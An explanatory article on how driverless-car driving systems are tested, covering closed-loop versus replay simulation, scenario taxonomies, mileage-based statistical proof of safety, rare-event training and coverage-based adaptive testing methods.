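# Adaptive testing of driverless cars and the coverage of rare scenarios

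## What a driving system decides and how it can be tested

A driverless car drives itself, with no human at the wheel, on the roads and in the conditions its makers designed it for. Its driving system, which standards call an "automated driving system", is the hardware and software that do the driving. By early 2026 Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to passengers in ten US cities, and Baidu's Apollo Go was running in Wuhan and other Chinese cities, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*.

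Testers want to know how a driving system will behave in traffic it has not yet encountered. This is hard to predict because the car's actions affect what the people around it do, so one starting situation can unfold in a great many ways. Situations that lead to crashes are also rare, so ordinary driving includes very few of them.

### The decision cycle

Most driving systems repeat the same four steps several times a second. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design. First, cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning feed software that uses a detailed map to help work out where the car is and what surrounds it. A prediction step then estimates where each nearby road user will go. A planner picks a path and speed for the next few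 seconds, and a controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some designs combine the middle steps in a single neural network but still repeat the same loop.

A car is travelling in the right-hand lane of a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). A van in the left-hand lane, 20 metres ahead and doing 20 metres per second, starts to move across. The sensors detect its drift towards the lane line, the predicted chance of a lane change goes up, the planner selects braking and the controller applies the brakes. A fraction of a second later the cycle runs again on new data, which differ partly because the car braked. The van is further away than it would have been without the braking, and the driver behind has seen the brake lights and is slowing too. If the car had held its speed, the van's driver might have glanced in the mirror and stayed in the left-hand lane.

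This makes a driving system harder to test than, say, a program that labels photographs. A wrong driving decision puts the car in a worse position for the next decision, whereas a wrong label doesn't change the next photograph.

### Log replay and closed-loop simulation

Simulation lets testers run such moments by the thousand, but somebody has to settle what the other road users do. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, write the problem as two update rules:

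$$S^{\text{car}}_{t+1} = p(M, S_{\le t}), \qquad S^{\text{others}}_{t+1} = q(M, S_{\le t})$$

Here $M$ is the map, $S_{\le t}$ is everything the road users have done up to time $t$, $p$ is the driving system and $q$ is whatever moves the rest of the traffic. In log replay, $q$ takes each road user's next position from a recording of real traffic, regardless of what the tested car does. In closed-loop simulation, the driving system's actions change what happens next, so $q$ has to respond to what the tested car has just done.

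The difference shows up as soon as the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded car did. Suppose the recorded car held 25 metres per second for four seconds after the van began to move, with another car following 16 metres behind at the same speed. The tested car instead brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the moment the van moves. After $t$ seconds it is $t^2$ metres behind the recorded car's position, so at four seconds it is 16 metres behind, and the replayed follower, still travelling at 25 metres per second, hits it. The simulator logs a collision, although the tested car was more cautious than the recorded one and any attentive driver behind it would have slowed.

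Replay can also make a system look better than it is. A driver who gave way to the recorded car will give way to the tested car too, even if the tested car's behaviour gives little reason to do so.

Zhang and colleagues measured how badly replay breaks down. They built 2,636 scenarios from recorded driving in which the car turns elsewhere, shifts sideways, or speeds up, slows or stops when the recorded car did not. With the other vehicles on replay, 83.46% of the scenarios produced at least one collision with the car. That figure is no estimate for everyday simulation, because Zhang and colleagues picked cases in which the others had to react. When they let learned traffic models steer the other vehicles, the average number of vehicles that hit the car through their own fault fell from 0.98 per scenario to about 0.14 for the best models and 0.62 for the worst. The models still had trouble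 with a car they did not control. One of them, SMART, caused about 0.01 such collisions per scenario when it steered every vehicle including the tested one, and 0.14 when the tested car went its own way. (When the tested car went its own way, it followed a path that the researchers had fixed in advance, so those runs cover only the traffic's half of the loop.)

Some researchers still defend replay, mostly for training. *DriveMLP* (2026) deliberately trains a driving policy among replayed vehicles because the recorded expert's path would no longer be a valid example to learn from if the traffic reacted. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports mixed results. Reactive traffic cut collisions by more than 23% in the first second of a run, but the cars trained among replayed vehicles did better between four and six seconds, perhaps because vehicles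 on recorded paths act as anchors.

The case for replay is narrower in testing. Replay is the most faithful option while the tested car stays close to the recorded path, but it becomes less faithful the further the car departs from it. This limits its value, because a system that always stayed close would hardly need the test. Closed-loop simulation removes that limit, but its results depend on how well the simulator matches the road. *RECAST* (2026) found that even the method used to render the other car changed one camera-based planner's results in the same encounters, including cut-ins.

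### Operating domain and scenarios

A driving system only has to work within its operating domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its makers designed it (called the "operational design domain" in standards). A driverless taxi's domain might be the streets of one city in all weather except heavy snow, while a motorway system's might be dry, divided roads at up to 110 km/h. The domain determines which situations count in testing. If developers cannot fix a failure, they can shrink the domain instead.

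Inside the domain, testers work with scenarios, which are short stretches of traffic described by the road, its users and what they do. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail for describing scenarios. The field still uses these levels, and the van's manoeuvre, a cut-in, can be described at each of them.

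- A functional scenario is in words: "on a two-lane motorway, a vehicle in the left lane moves into the right lane ahead of the tested car."
- A logical scenario puts ranges on the parameters. The gap at the start of the move lies between 5 and 60 metres, and the speed difference (the tested car's speed minus the other vehicle's) between −5 and 15 metres per second. It can also state how likely each value is and how the values depend on one another.
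- A concrete scenario has a number for every parameter: a gap of 20 metres, a speed difference of 5 metres per second.

Only a concrete scenario can be run. It becomes a test case once somebody adds the behaviour expected of the car and a way to tell a pass from a fail. A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. Even a coarse grid, with steps of one metre and one metre per second, gives 1,176 cut-ins from the ranges above. Four more parameters with ten values each, such as rain or the follower's distance, bring the total to nearly 12 million.

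The gap and the speed difference are enough to describe a cut-in only under strong assumptions. Once the other vehicle begins to move sideways, Liu and colleagues have it hold its speed and ignore the tested car, which makes the encounter easy to repeat on a test track. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes a more complicated cut-in recorded on the road, in which a vehicle overtook the recording car, moved in ahead of it, slowed down, then sped up and pulled out again. The paper fits a polynomial with six coefficients to each stage of the movement. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) points out that a "concrete" scenario has come to mean either one with fixed values for a few attributes or one with a fixed trajectory for every participant. If the other driver can react, fixing the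 gap and the speed difference determines how the encounter begins but not how it continues.

The gap $d$ and the speed difference $v$ give a quick measure of difficulty. If the other vehicle holds its speed, the tested car must lose all of the speed difference before the gap closes, which takes constant braking of at least $v^2/(2d)$. For 20 metres and 5 metres per second, that is about 0.6 metres per second squared, which is barely noticeable. For 10 metres and 10 metres per second it is 5, which is hard braking, and a half-second delay before the brakes act doubles it to 10, roughly the limit of good tyres on dry asphalt. For 5 metres and 15 metres per second it is 22.5, which no ordinary car can achieve.

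Liu and colleagues use required braking and data on human driving to sort cut-ins into five levels of risk, from trivial to infeasible, and they draw no tests from either extreme. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that impossible cases lead testers to reject a sound system for crashes it could not have avoided, while very easy cases let a bad system pass without having to respond to anything.

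### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

A car can crash even when every part is in working order, for example because low sun washes out a camera image or the planner leaves too little room. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers such hazards in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers call ISO 21448 or SOTIF. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the driving system behaves hazardously in them. The examples below apply this scheme to the cut-in.

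| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a cut-in at 40 metres on a dry road, which the system has handled in tests | Area 2: a cut-in at 10 metres that ended in a simulated collision and awaits a fix |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a cut-in by a vehicle type nobody has tried, which the system would handle | Area 3: a cut-in against low sun that nobody has tried, in which the system would hit the other vehicle |

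Much of the testing is done because of area 3, the unknown unsafe scenarios. The standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), describes two steps for dealing with them. Finding a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2. Improving the system, or restricting where it may drive, then moves it to area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates the first step. Its software flags an area 3 scenario when a generated layout makes a simulated vehicle breach its safety limits, and engineers then take over.

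*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of unknown scenario: those that contain an unknown factor and those that combine familiar factors in an unknown way. For example, testers may have tried sudden cut-ins and glare separately but missed a sudden cut-in with glare. The second kind seems harder to test exhaustively, because the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added.

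The grid's areas represent numbers of scenarios, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress, but the danger also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. Moving a thousand very rare scenarios into area 1 may save fewer lives than fixing one common one. Engineers can use the grid to decide what to do with a failure they have found, but not to estimate how many remain undiscovered. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds that ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to measure the number and probability of the hazardous scenarios. ISO is revising the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which was at the working-draft stage again in July 2026.

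### Three aims of testing

People say "the car passed its tests" about three quite different exercises.

One way to test a driving system is to run it through a set list of cases, much as a learner takes a driving exam. Passing each case shows basic competence in situations that somebody thought of beforehand, but any wider conclusion rests on an assumption about the cases in between. Liu and colleagues assume that a system which passes one cut-in will very probably pass others with similar numbers, and they apply this assumption to a narrower range of cases when the cut-in is harder. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems for two related kinds of consistency: whether passing a harder case meant passing easier ones, and whether a system that completed a manoeuvre from its start could also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight fell short. Testers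 should therefore check Liu and colleagues' assumption instead of taking it for granted, although this result does not refute it for any particular car.

Finding failures is a different task, in which the tester deliberately looks for collisions that nobody had foreseen. The number of failures found is a poor measure of how dangerous the car is, because it depends on which scenarios the tester chose. Suppose 1,000 simulated cut-ins, all with gaps under 10 metres and high closing speeds, produce 200 collisions, or one in every five runs. If only one real cut-in in 50,000 is that severe, and the runs match the mix of cut-ins within that severe group, then severe cut-ins would cause four collisions per million cut-ins overall.

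Estimating how often failures occur needs exactly that correction, over every kind of situation:

$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_x P(x)\, P(\text{crash} \mid x)$$

Each scenario $x$ is weighted by its probability $P(x)$ under the naturalistic distribution, which describes ordinary traffic. The result is an average crash rate that a regulator can compare with the rate for human drivers. A car could have a low average rate and still hit nearly every pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus, because that scenario is rare. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society.

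A single programme can pursue more than one of these aims. The second half of Liu and colleagues' scheme, for example, estimates a crash rate and also collects unforeseen failures. The conclusions still have to be drawn separately, and they rest on several kinds of evidence. Statistical theory shows how far a fleet must drive before a low crash count is informative. Coverage measures show how much of a defined set of situations the tests have reached. Simulated searches look for specific scenarios in which the driving system fails. Accelerated estimates sample dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic, then correct the crash rate for the oversampling. In adaptive traffic, surrounding vehicles change their manoeuvres in response to the tested car during the test. Staged trials put a complete driving system through chosen encounters under controlled conditions. Comparisons between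 simulator and road check whether a simulated failure or success would happen in a real car. Fleet crash records show how often driverless cars crash in service. Recalls and crash investigations trace particular failures back to scenarios that testers missed.

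## How many miles would prove a car safe

The obvious way to learn how often a driving system crashes is to let it drive in ordinary traffic and count the crashes. Nobody has to choose the scenarios, because the cars encounter them in their natural proportions. But the cars must drive a very long way before the count is reliable.

### Driving without a crash

Suppose a car has the same small probability $p$ of some event, such as a crash, in every mile, and one mile has no effect on the next. The probability of driving $n$ miles without the event is then $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the run has to be so long that a car with a rate of exactly $p$ would get through it at most 5% of the time:

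$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step works because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$.

Human drivers in Michigan had about 3 crashes per million miles between 2016 and 2021, according to the state data that Liu and colleagues use as their benchmark. With $p = 3 \times 10^{-6}$, the rule requires a million miles without a crash, which 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour could drive in under three weeks. Deaths are far rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in the US in 2013, so the rule requires about 275 million miles without a death.

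The 95% means that an unsafe car would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. It isn't the probability that the car is safe, which also depends on what we had reason to believe about the car before the test.

A safe car can also fail the test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe as human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time. One death doesn't rule the car out, but it raises the required distance from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$, or 435 million miles.

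### Measuring the rate

A regulator may want to know the rate itself, not just that it lies below some limit. The natural estimate is the number of events divided by the miles driven. In $n$ miles the expected number of events is $np$, and for rare, independent events the standard deviation of the count is about $\sqrt{np}$. Dividing one by the other gives the relative error of simple random testing:

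$$\text{relative error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Measuring a rate with an error of 10% therefore takes 100 events. That means about 33 million miles for crashes, at 3 per million miles, and about 9 billion miles for deaths. Halving the error takes four times the distance. A safer car needs more miles than a dangerous one to reach the same relative precision, because it has crashes and deaths less often.

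Real crashes also cluster, for instance in a snowstorm or at one badly marked junction. Miles that share a cause of failure provide less information than independent miles, so these figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the argument well known in this field with *Driving to safety*, a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of at the time, driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. They asked how many miles the fleet would have to drive to show that its rate of deaths, injuries or crashes was no worse than the human rate, to measure that rate to within 20%, and to show that it was 20% lower than the human rate.

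| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no events | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than this, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

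The 8.8 billion miles nearly match the 9 billion derived above because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so "within 20%" means a standard error of about 10%.

For the comparison with human drivers, Kalra and Paddock used

$$n = \lambda_{\text{car}} \left( \frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_{\text{human}} - \lambda_{\text{car}}} \right)^2$$

where the $\lambda$s are the two death rates per mile, 1.645 sets the 95% confidence and 0.842 the 80% chance of detection. The gap between the rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. A car 5% safer than people would need 215 billion miles.

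Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate and changes over time. It had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to the 1.09 they used. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, puts it at 1.10 for 2025 in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), nearly the same as twelve years earlier. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that it then fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the required death-free run lengthens to 294 million miles.

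Critics have objected more to the imaginary fleet than to the formulas. Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, argued on a safety engineers' mailing list that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and called the 400-year figure silly. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before allowing it, whereas a fleet of 100,000 cars assumes it has already been allowed. Both are right, but they are answering different questions. The years in the table reflect the small test fleets of 2016, but the number of miles needed does not depend on fleet size. Driving those miles with a large fleet exposes the public to the risk that the miles are meant to measure.

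Strigini also points out that he and Bev Littlewood made the argument in 1993, using aircraft software as the example. They found that the flying done before certification added almost nothing to the case for claiming an accident probability of one in a billion per hour. Some targets for driverless cars approach that level. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, asks for about one failure in 100 million hours for safety-critical tasks. By the $3/p$ rule, showing this would take 300 million failure-free hours, or 7.5 billion miles at 25 miles per hour.

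### When the car or the city changes

This assumes that the car's crash rate stays constant while the miles accumulate. A software update changes how likely the car is to crash in each scenario, and a new city, season or traffic pattern changes how often each scenario occurs, so miles driven before either kind of change measure a different crash rate.

If a company updated its software every three months, Kalra and Paddock's fleet would drive about 5.5 million miles on each version. Driving those miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below 55 per 100 million miles, which is 50 times the human rate. Fifty versions would together reach the 275 million miles, but the total would describe their average safety, and 49 of them would no longer be in use. If the latest update introduced a fault that kills someone every 20 million miles, the earlier versions' mileage would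 not reveal it.

Discarding the old miles seems wasteful, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much old evidence still counts when the car stays the same but the season changes. In their invented example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and an assessor is 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. Under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from winter can replace about 120 from summer. Additional winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the assessor's 10% doubt that the car is as safe in summer.

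### Starting from prior evidence

The $3/p$ rule assumes no knowledge of the car before its first mile. But developers already have evidence from design reviews, simulation and checks on the simpler safety software that can stop the car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this evidence can reduce the test miles needed.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the human rate. The odds are 9 to 1, and a 95% probability requires 19 to 1. To be conservative, Zhao and colleagues put the remaining 10% on the case that is hardest to rule out, a car only just worse than a human driver. Each mile without a death then favours the good car slightly, and the required distance $n$ solves

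$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \, e^{(p-\varepsilon)n} = 19$$

with $p$ the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ a rate 100 times lower. The answer is 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the answer is 476 million.

The same method can estimate how many miles an updated version must drive. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. It can need more because the strong initial belief concerned the old version and applies to the new one only through the claim that it is no worse. The old version may have been extremely safe and the update may have made it worse. The old version's miles cannot count against that possibility,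 and a very long clean record makes it look more likely, so past a certain point extra mileage on the old version increases the mileage the new one needs.

The argument therefore depends on whether anybody can justify "99% confident that it is no worse". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that when software relies on machine learning, data from earlier versions is probably unusable for a reliability claim, because nobody can explain the models well enough to say what a change has left intact. That seems about right for a retrained planner, but too strong for a small change to a separate, well-understood safety monitor. Zhao and colleagues' method shows how much depends on the initial belief, but does not supply that belief.

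Another approach is to build confidence gradually after launch instead of proving the whole claim beforehand. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a company deploys in stages, and safe operation at each stage supports a prediction over a limited stretch of future driving. This keeps risk small while confidence is low. But Salako and Muhammad find that logs which count a safety monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

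### Counting more frequent events

Crashes and injuries happen far more often than deaths, so their rates take far fewer miles to measure, as Kalra and Paddock's table shows. A fleet can establish a low crash rate in a few million miles. Drawing a conclusion about deaths from that rate requires assuming that the car's crashes are as deadly as human drivers' crashes, and there is no strong reason to expect that. A car that almost never bumps into anything in slow traffic but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at night might have half the human crash rate, but if each crash were three times as likely to kill, its death rate would be 50% higher than that of human drivers.

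The human benchmark is also less certain for minor events. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported, and they allow for a true human crash rate of 382 per 100 million miles instead of the reported 190. A company that logs every minor crash will therefore look less safe than it is when compared with the reported human rate.

Disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over, are even more frequent. Zhao and colleagues think the downward trend in disengagements is useful for planning, but they argue against basing safety claims on it.

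### The curse of rarity

Rare events are a problem for training driving software as well as for measuring it. Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* and presented a theorem about it.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of driving examples, calculates how the network's weights should change to improve the result on each one, and averages those changes. It uses this average, called the gradient estimate, to update the weights. If only one example in a million is safety-critical, a batch of 1,000 has about a one in a thousand chance of containing at least one.

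Liu and Feng compare the usual average with one that sets every non-critical example's contribution to zero. If $q$ is the share of critical examples, the variances of the two averages satisfy

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge \frac{1}{q}\, \sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$$

The lower limit on this ratio therefore rises tenfold each time critical events become ten times rarer. At a frequency of one in a million, the variance of the usual signal is at least a million times that of the filtered one.

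The result needs two assumptions:

- Non-critical examples cancel out. Their average contribution to the gradient is zero, so that leaving them out does not bias the signal.
- The squared size of an example's contribution has nothing to do with whether the example is critical.

Cancellation is a reasonable approximation when researchers train the other vehicles in a test to challenge the tested car, because uneventful driving contains almost no information about how to do that. Liu and Feng add that the variance increases steeply even if the average is only close to zero. The assumption about size holds best at the start of training, when the weights are random and the network reacts similarly to critical and ordinary examples. Later, critical examples may well produce larger corrections than ordinary ones, in which case the factor of $1/q$ would no longer follow.

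People often simplify the theorem to a tenfold growth in the variance of the signal itself. That is true only if the variance of the filtered signal does not shrink in proportion to the frequency of critical events. Liu and Feng state this condition and expect the filtered variance to hold steady. But if contributions keep the same typical size and fewer of them are critical, the filtered variance does shrink, and the variance of the full signal stays about the same. Training still suffers, because the useful part of the signal comes entirely from the critical examples and weakens as they become rarer, while the noise remains. Liu and Feng (2022) also make this point in an earlier version of the paper.

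Training only on crashes would not solve the problem because, as the earlier version explains, a driving system also has to learn from near misses, in which its response worked. Further improvement also gets harder as the car gets better, because it meets fewer critical moments per mile, leaving its developers fewer to learn from and fewer to count. The corresponding remedy for measuring crash rates is importance sampling, which tests dangerous cases more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for this.

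### Simulated miles

Simulation seems to offer a way to accumulate enough miles, since computers can run it around the clock. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on the road. If simulated miles counted as much as road miles, 10 billion would be enough to measure a human-level death rate to within 10%.

Simulated miles can't simply be plugged into the formulas above, which require miles drawn at random from the traffic that the claim is about. Developers choose what to simulate, and even a poor driving system can cover many miles of empty motorway without crashing. They also use simulation to try out changes, so a large total may be spread over thousands of software versions, most of which never reached the road.

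Hazards missing from the simulator are a harder problem. If the simulator never produces low sun on a wet road, no simulated crash can have that cause, however long the simulator runs. Longer runs reduce the random error in the simulated crash rate, but not the difference between that rate and the real one.

A count of simulated miles therefore needs evidence that the simulator produces the same kinds of crashes as the road, and about as often. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the Michigan records, and the mix of crash types and locations was close to that in the city of Ann Arbor. This supports their model of human traffic, but it cannot show that a driving system's cameras and software would fail in the simulator as they do on the road, because the comparison included only simulated human drivers. Even with such a simulator,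 Liu and colleagues consider it impractical just to accumulate miles, because the events they need to observe are as rare in faithful simulated traffic as on real roads.

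## Measuring how much of the scenario space has been tested

Testers can list the scenarios a car might meet and measure coverage, the share of them they have run, instead of accumulating miles. They can measure coverage without waiting for crashes, and use the gaps to decide where to test next. But the list soon becomes too long to run in full, so any coverage figure depends on an assumption about the scenarios between the ones they have run.

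### Combinations of parameters

A scenario with ten parameters and ten possible values for each has $10^{10}$, or 10 billion, concrete versions. At one run per second, a simulator would need 317 years to run them all. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts the statistically required test distance into a number of scenarios and compares it with the number a developer could feasibly simulate. The required number is about ten times the feasible number.

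Software engineers often shorten lists of test cases by assuming that most faults depend on only a few parameters at once. In pairwise testing, every value of each parameter appears at least once alongside every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters with ten values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values. That makes 4,500 combinations to cover, but a single run covers 45 of them.

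It turns out that 121 runs are enough. Number the parameters from 0 to 9 and their values likewise. Then, for every choice of two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 10, run a test in which parameter $i$ has the value

$$(a + i\,b) \bmod 11$$

that is, the remainder after dividing $a + ib$ by 11. Because 11 is a prime number, any two parameters go through every combination of their values exactly once. (The value 10 sometimes comes up and doesn't exist, so the tester puts any of the ten real values in its place.)

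Testing every pair of values saves many runs but misses most combinations of three. Suppose a car fails only when a short gap, a wet road and low sun coincide. Any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values, and 121 runs can include at most 121 of them, or 12%. Covering every combination of three takes at least 1,000 runs, which can still miss a fault that needs four conditions. A car that passes a test with a short gap and a wet road may also fail another test with the same pair, because the first may have had a low closing speed that made it easy.

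### Safe, unsafe and unknown regions

Distances and speeds vary continuously, so fixed values represent them poorly. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) instead presents GUARD, a method that divides the whole range of settings into regions where the car passes, regions where it fails and regions where the tests so far are inconclusive.

Each simulated run produces a number, the smallest distance between the car and anything else, and the car passes if this is at least 1 metre. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that here serves as the surrogate model, then predicts the distance at settings that nobody has run. For each setting $\theta$ it gives a best guess $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, which grows with the distance from the nearest tests. The probability of a pass is

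$$P(\text{pass at } \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(\theta) - 1}{\sigma(\theta)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the main comparison, GUARD labels a setting safe if this probability is at least 70%, unsafe if it is at most 30%, and unknown otherwise.

For example, two untested cut-ins might both have an uncertainty of 0.5 metres. If the model predicts a smallest distance of 1.6 metres for the first, its chance of a pass is 88% and it counts as safe. If the model predicts 1.1 metres for the second, its chance is 58% and it counts as unknown. GUARD next runs the setting with the highest value of $0.5\,\sigma - |\mu - 1|$, which favours settings that are uncertain or close to the border between passing and failing. The first cut-in scores −0.35 and the second 0.15, so GUARD would run the second before the first. The test is adaptive because each result influences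 which setting comes next.

Tu and colleagues tried the method on a motion planner in ten kinds of scenario, including cut-ins, merges and sudden braking. Each kind had five parameters and 1,000 runs. They estimated the true results from a much finer grid of runs.

| Method | Share of settings labelled safe or unsafe | Share of failing settings labelled unsafe | Share of "safe" settings that fail |
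|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| All pairs of values | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| All triples of values | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

Pairwise testing nominally covered 92% of the settings but missed three-quarters of the failures. It labels untested settings using runs that share two parameter values with them, and the other three parameters evidently affected the outcomes too. Testing triples of parameters instead of pairs didn't help, perhaps because the same 1,000 runs then allowed only 12 values per parameter instead of 30.

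GUARD did much better, but it left 41% of the failing settings without an "unsafe" label, and about one in 17 of the settings it labeled safe was unsafe. A stricter threshold makes the labels more reliable but leaves more of the space unknown. The model also assumes that the smallest distance changes smoothly from one setting to the next, and it cannot yet handle parameters such as the type of vehicle. Its percentages are shares of the parameter ranges, not of real traffic, so they don't give a crash rate.

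The map of regions is probably most useful after a software update, when earlier test miles lose much of their value. Tu and colleagues compared their planner with a more aggressive version and found that the failing share rose from 18.5% to 24.0%. By overlaying the two maps, they could also identify settings where only the aggressive version failed, such as a lane change beside merging traffic that ended in a collision.

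### How many cut-ins are enough

Liu and colleagues need fewer runs because they want a test that an outside body could also stage on a track. Their Behavioral Competency Test checks 14 driving skills, including responding to a cut-in, and selects cases in proportion to their difficulty.

Difficulty here means the braking a cut-in requires, which places it in one of five risk levels. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and set the boundaries between levels by how hard human drivers braked. Drivers exceeded 0.27 metres per second squared in about 80% of cases, 1.96 in about 10% and 4.41 in about 1%. These three thresholds separate trivial, low, medium and high risk. A cut-in that requires more than 7.06, roughly what tyres can deliver on a dry road, counts as infeasible. The cut-in with a 20-metre gap and a speed difference of 5 metres per second requires 0.6,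 so it is low risk. With a 10-metre gap and a speed difference of 10 metres per second, it requires 5 and is high risk.

A pass then counts for a neighbourhood of similar cases, whose radius is the inverse of the risk $\delta$:

$$\gamma(c) = \frac{1}{\delta(c)}$$

Here $c$ stands for a gap and a speed difference. If low, medium and high risk had the values 1, 2 and 4 (invented for illustration), the radii would be 1, a half and a quarter. Area is proportional to the square of the radius, so one low-risk pass would cover as much of the diagram as 16 high-risk passes. The chosen cases therefore cluster where braking is hardest.

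To decide when to stop, Liu and colleagues combine the passes $c_1, \dots, c_n$ into a confidence level:

$$p(\text{fail at } c) \propto \delta(c) \prod_{i} p(\text{fail at } c \mid \text{pass at } c_i)$$

$$\text{Conf}(n) = 1 - \int_{\mathcal{C}} p(\text{fail at } c)\, q(c)\, dc$$

The product runs over every passed case whose neighbourhood contains $c$, $\mathcal{C}$ is the union of all the neighbourhoods, and $q$ weights each point in proportion to its radius. The number of cases needed is the smallest $n$ for which the confidence exceeds the target.

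Suppose passing one test case leaves a 10% chance of failure at each point in its neighbourhood, ignoring the factor $\delta$. Where two neighbourhoods overlap, the chances multiply to 1%. If overlaps make up 40% of the covered region by weight, the average chance of failure is 6.4% and the confidence is 93.6%. Adding cases until the overlaps reach 56% raises the confidence above 95%. For a 95% target, Liu and colleagues arrive at 36 cases for the cut-in and 783 for all 14 skills, and they run each case three times.

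The 95% confidence applies only to $\mathcal{C}$, the region the integral covers. Gaps between neighbourhoods therefore don't lower it, and a cluster of passes in one corner could reach the target for that corner alone. The weights also favour easy cases, because these have larger radii. Readers can't recalculate the 36 because the paper doesn't give the risk values or the constant of proportionality. For the cut-in, the paper sets the probability of no hidden failure around a passed case to 1. Taken literally, this makes the confidence 100% after the first pass, so the number of cases would depend only on how many neighbourhoods it takes to fill the diagram.

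Nearly everything therefore depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case will very probably pass its neighbours. Li and colleagues' consistency tests already gave reason to check this assumption, and so do Liu and colleagues' own results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In left turns across oncoming traffic, it crashed in 2.56% of runs, or 7 of the 273 runs made by testing 91 cases three times each. Because 7 is not a multiple of three, at least one case must have produced both a pass and a crash from the same starting gap and speed. A pass therefore doesn't guarantee another pass in the same case, let alone in a neighbouring one.

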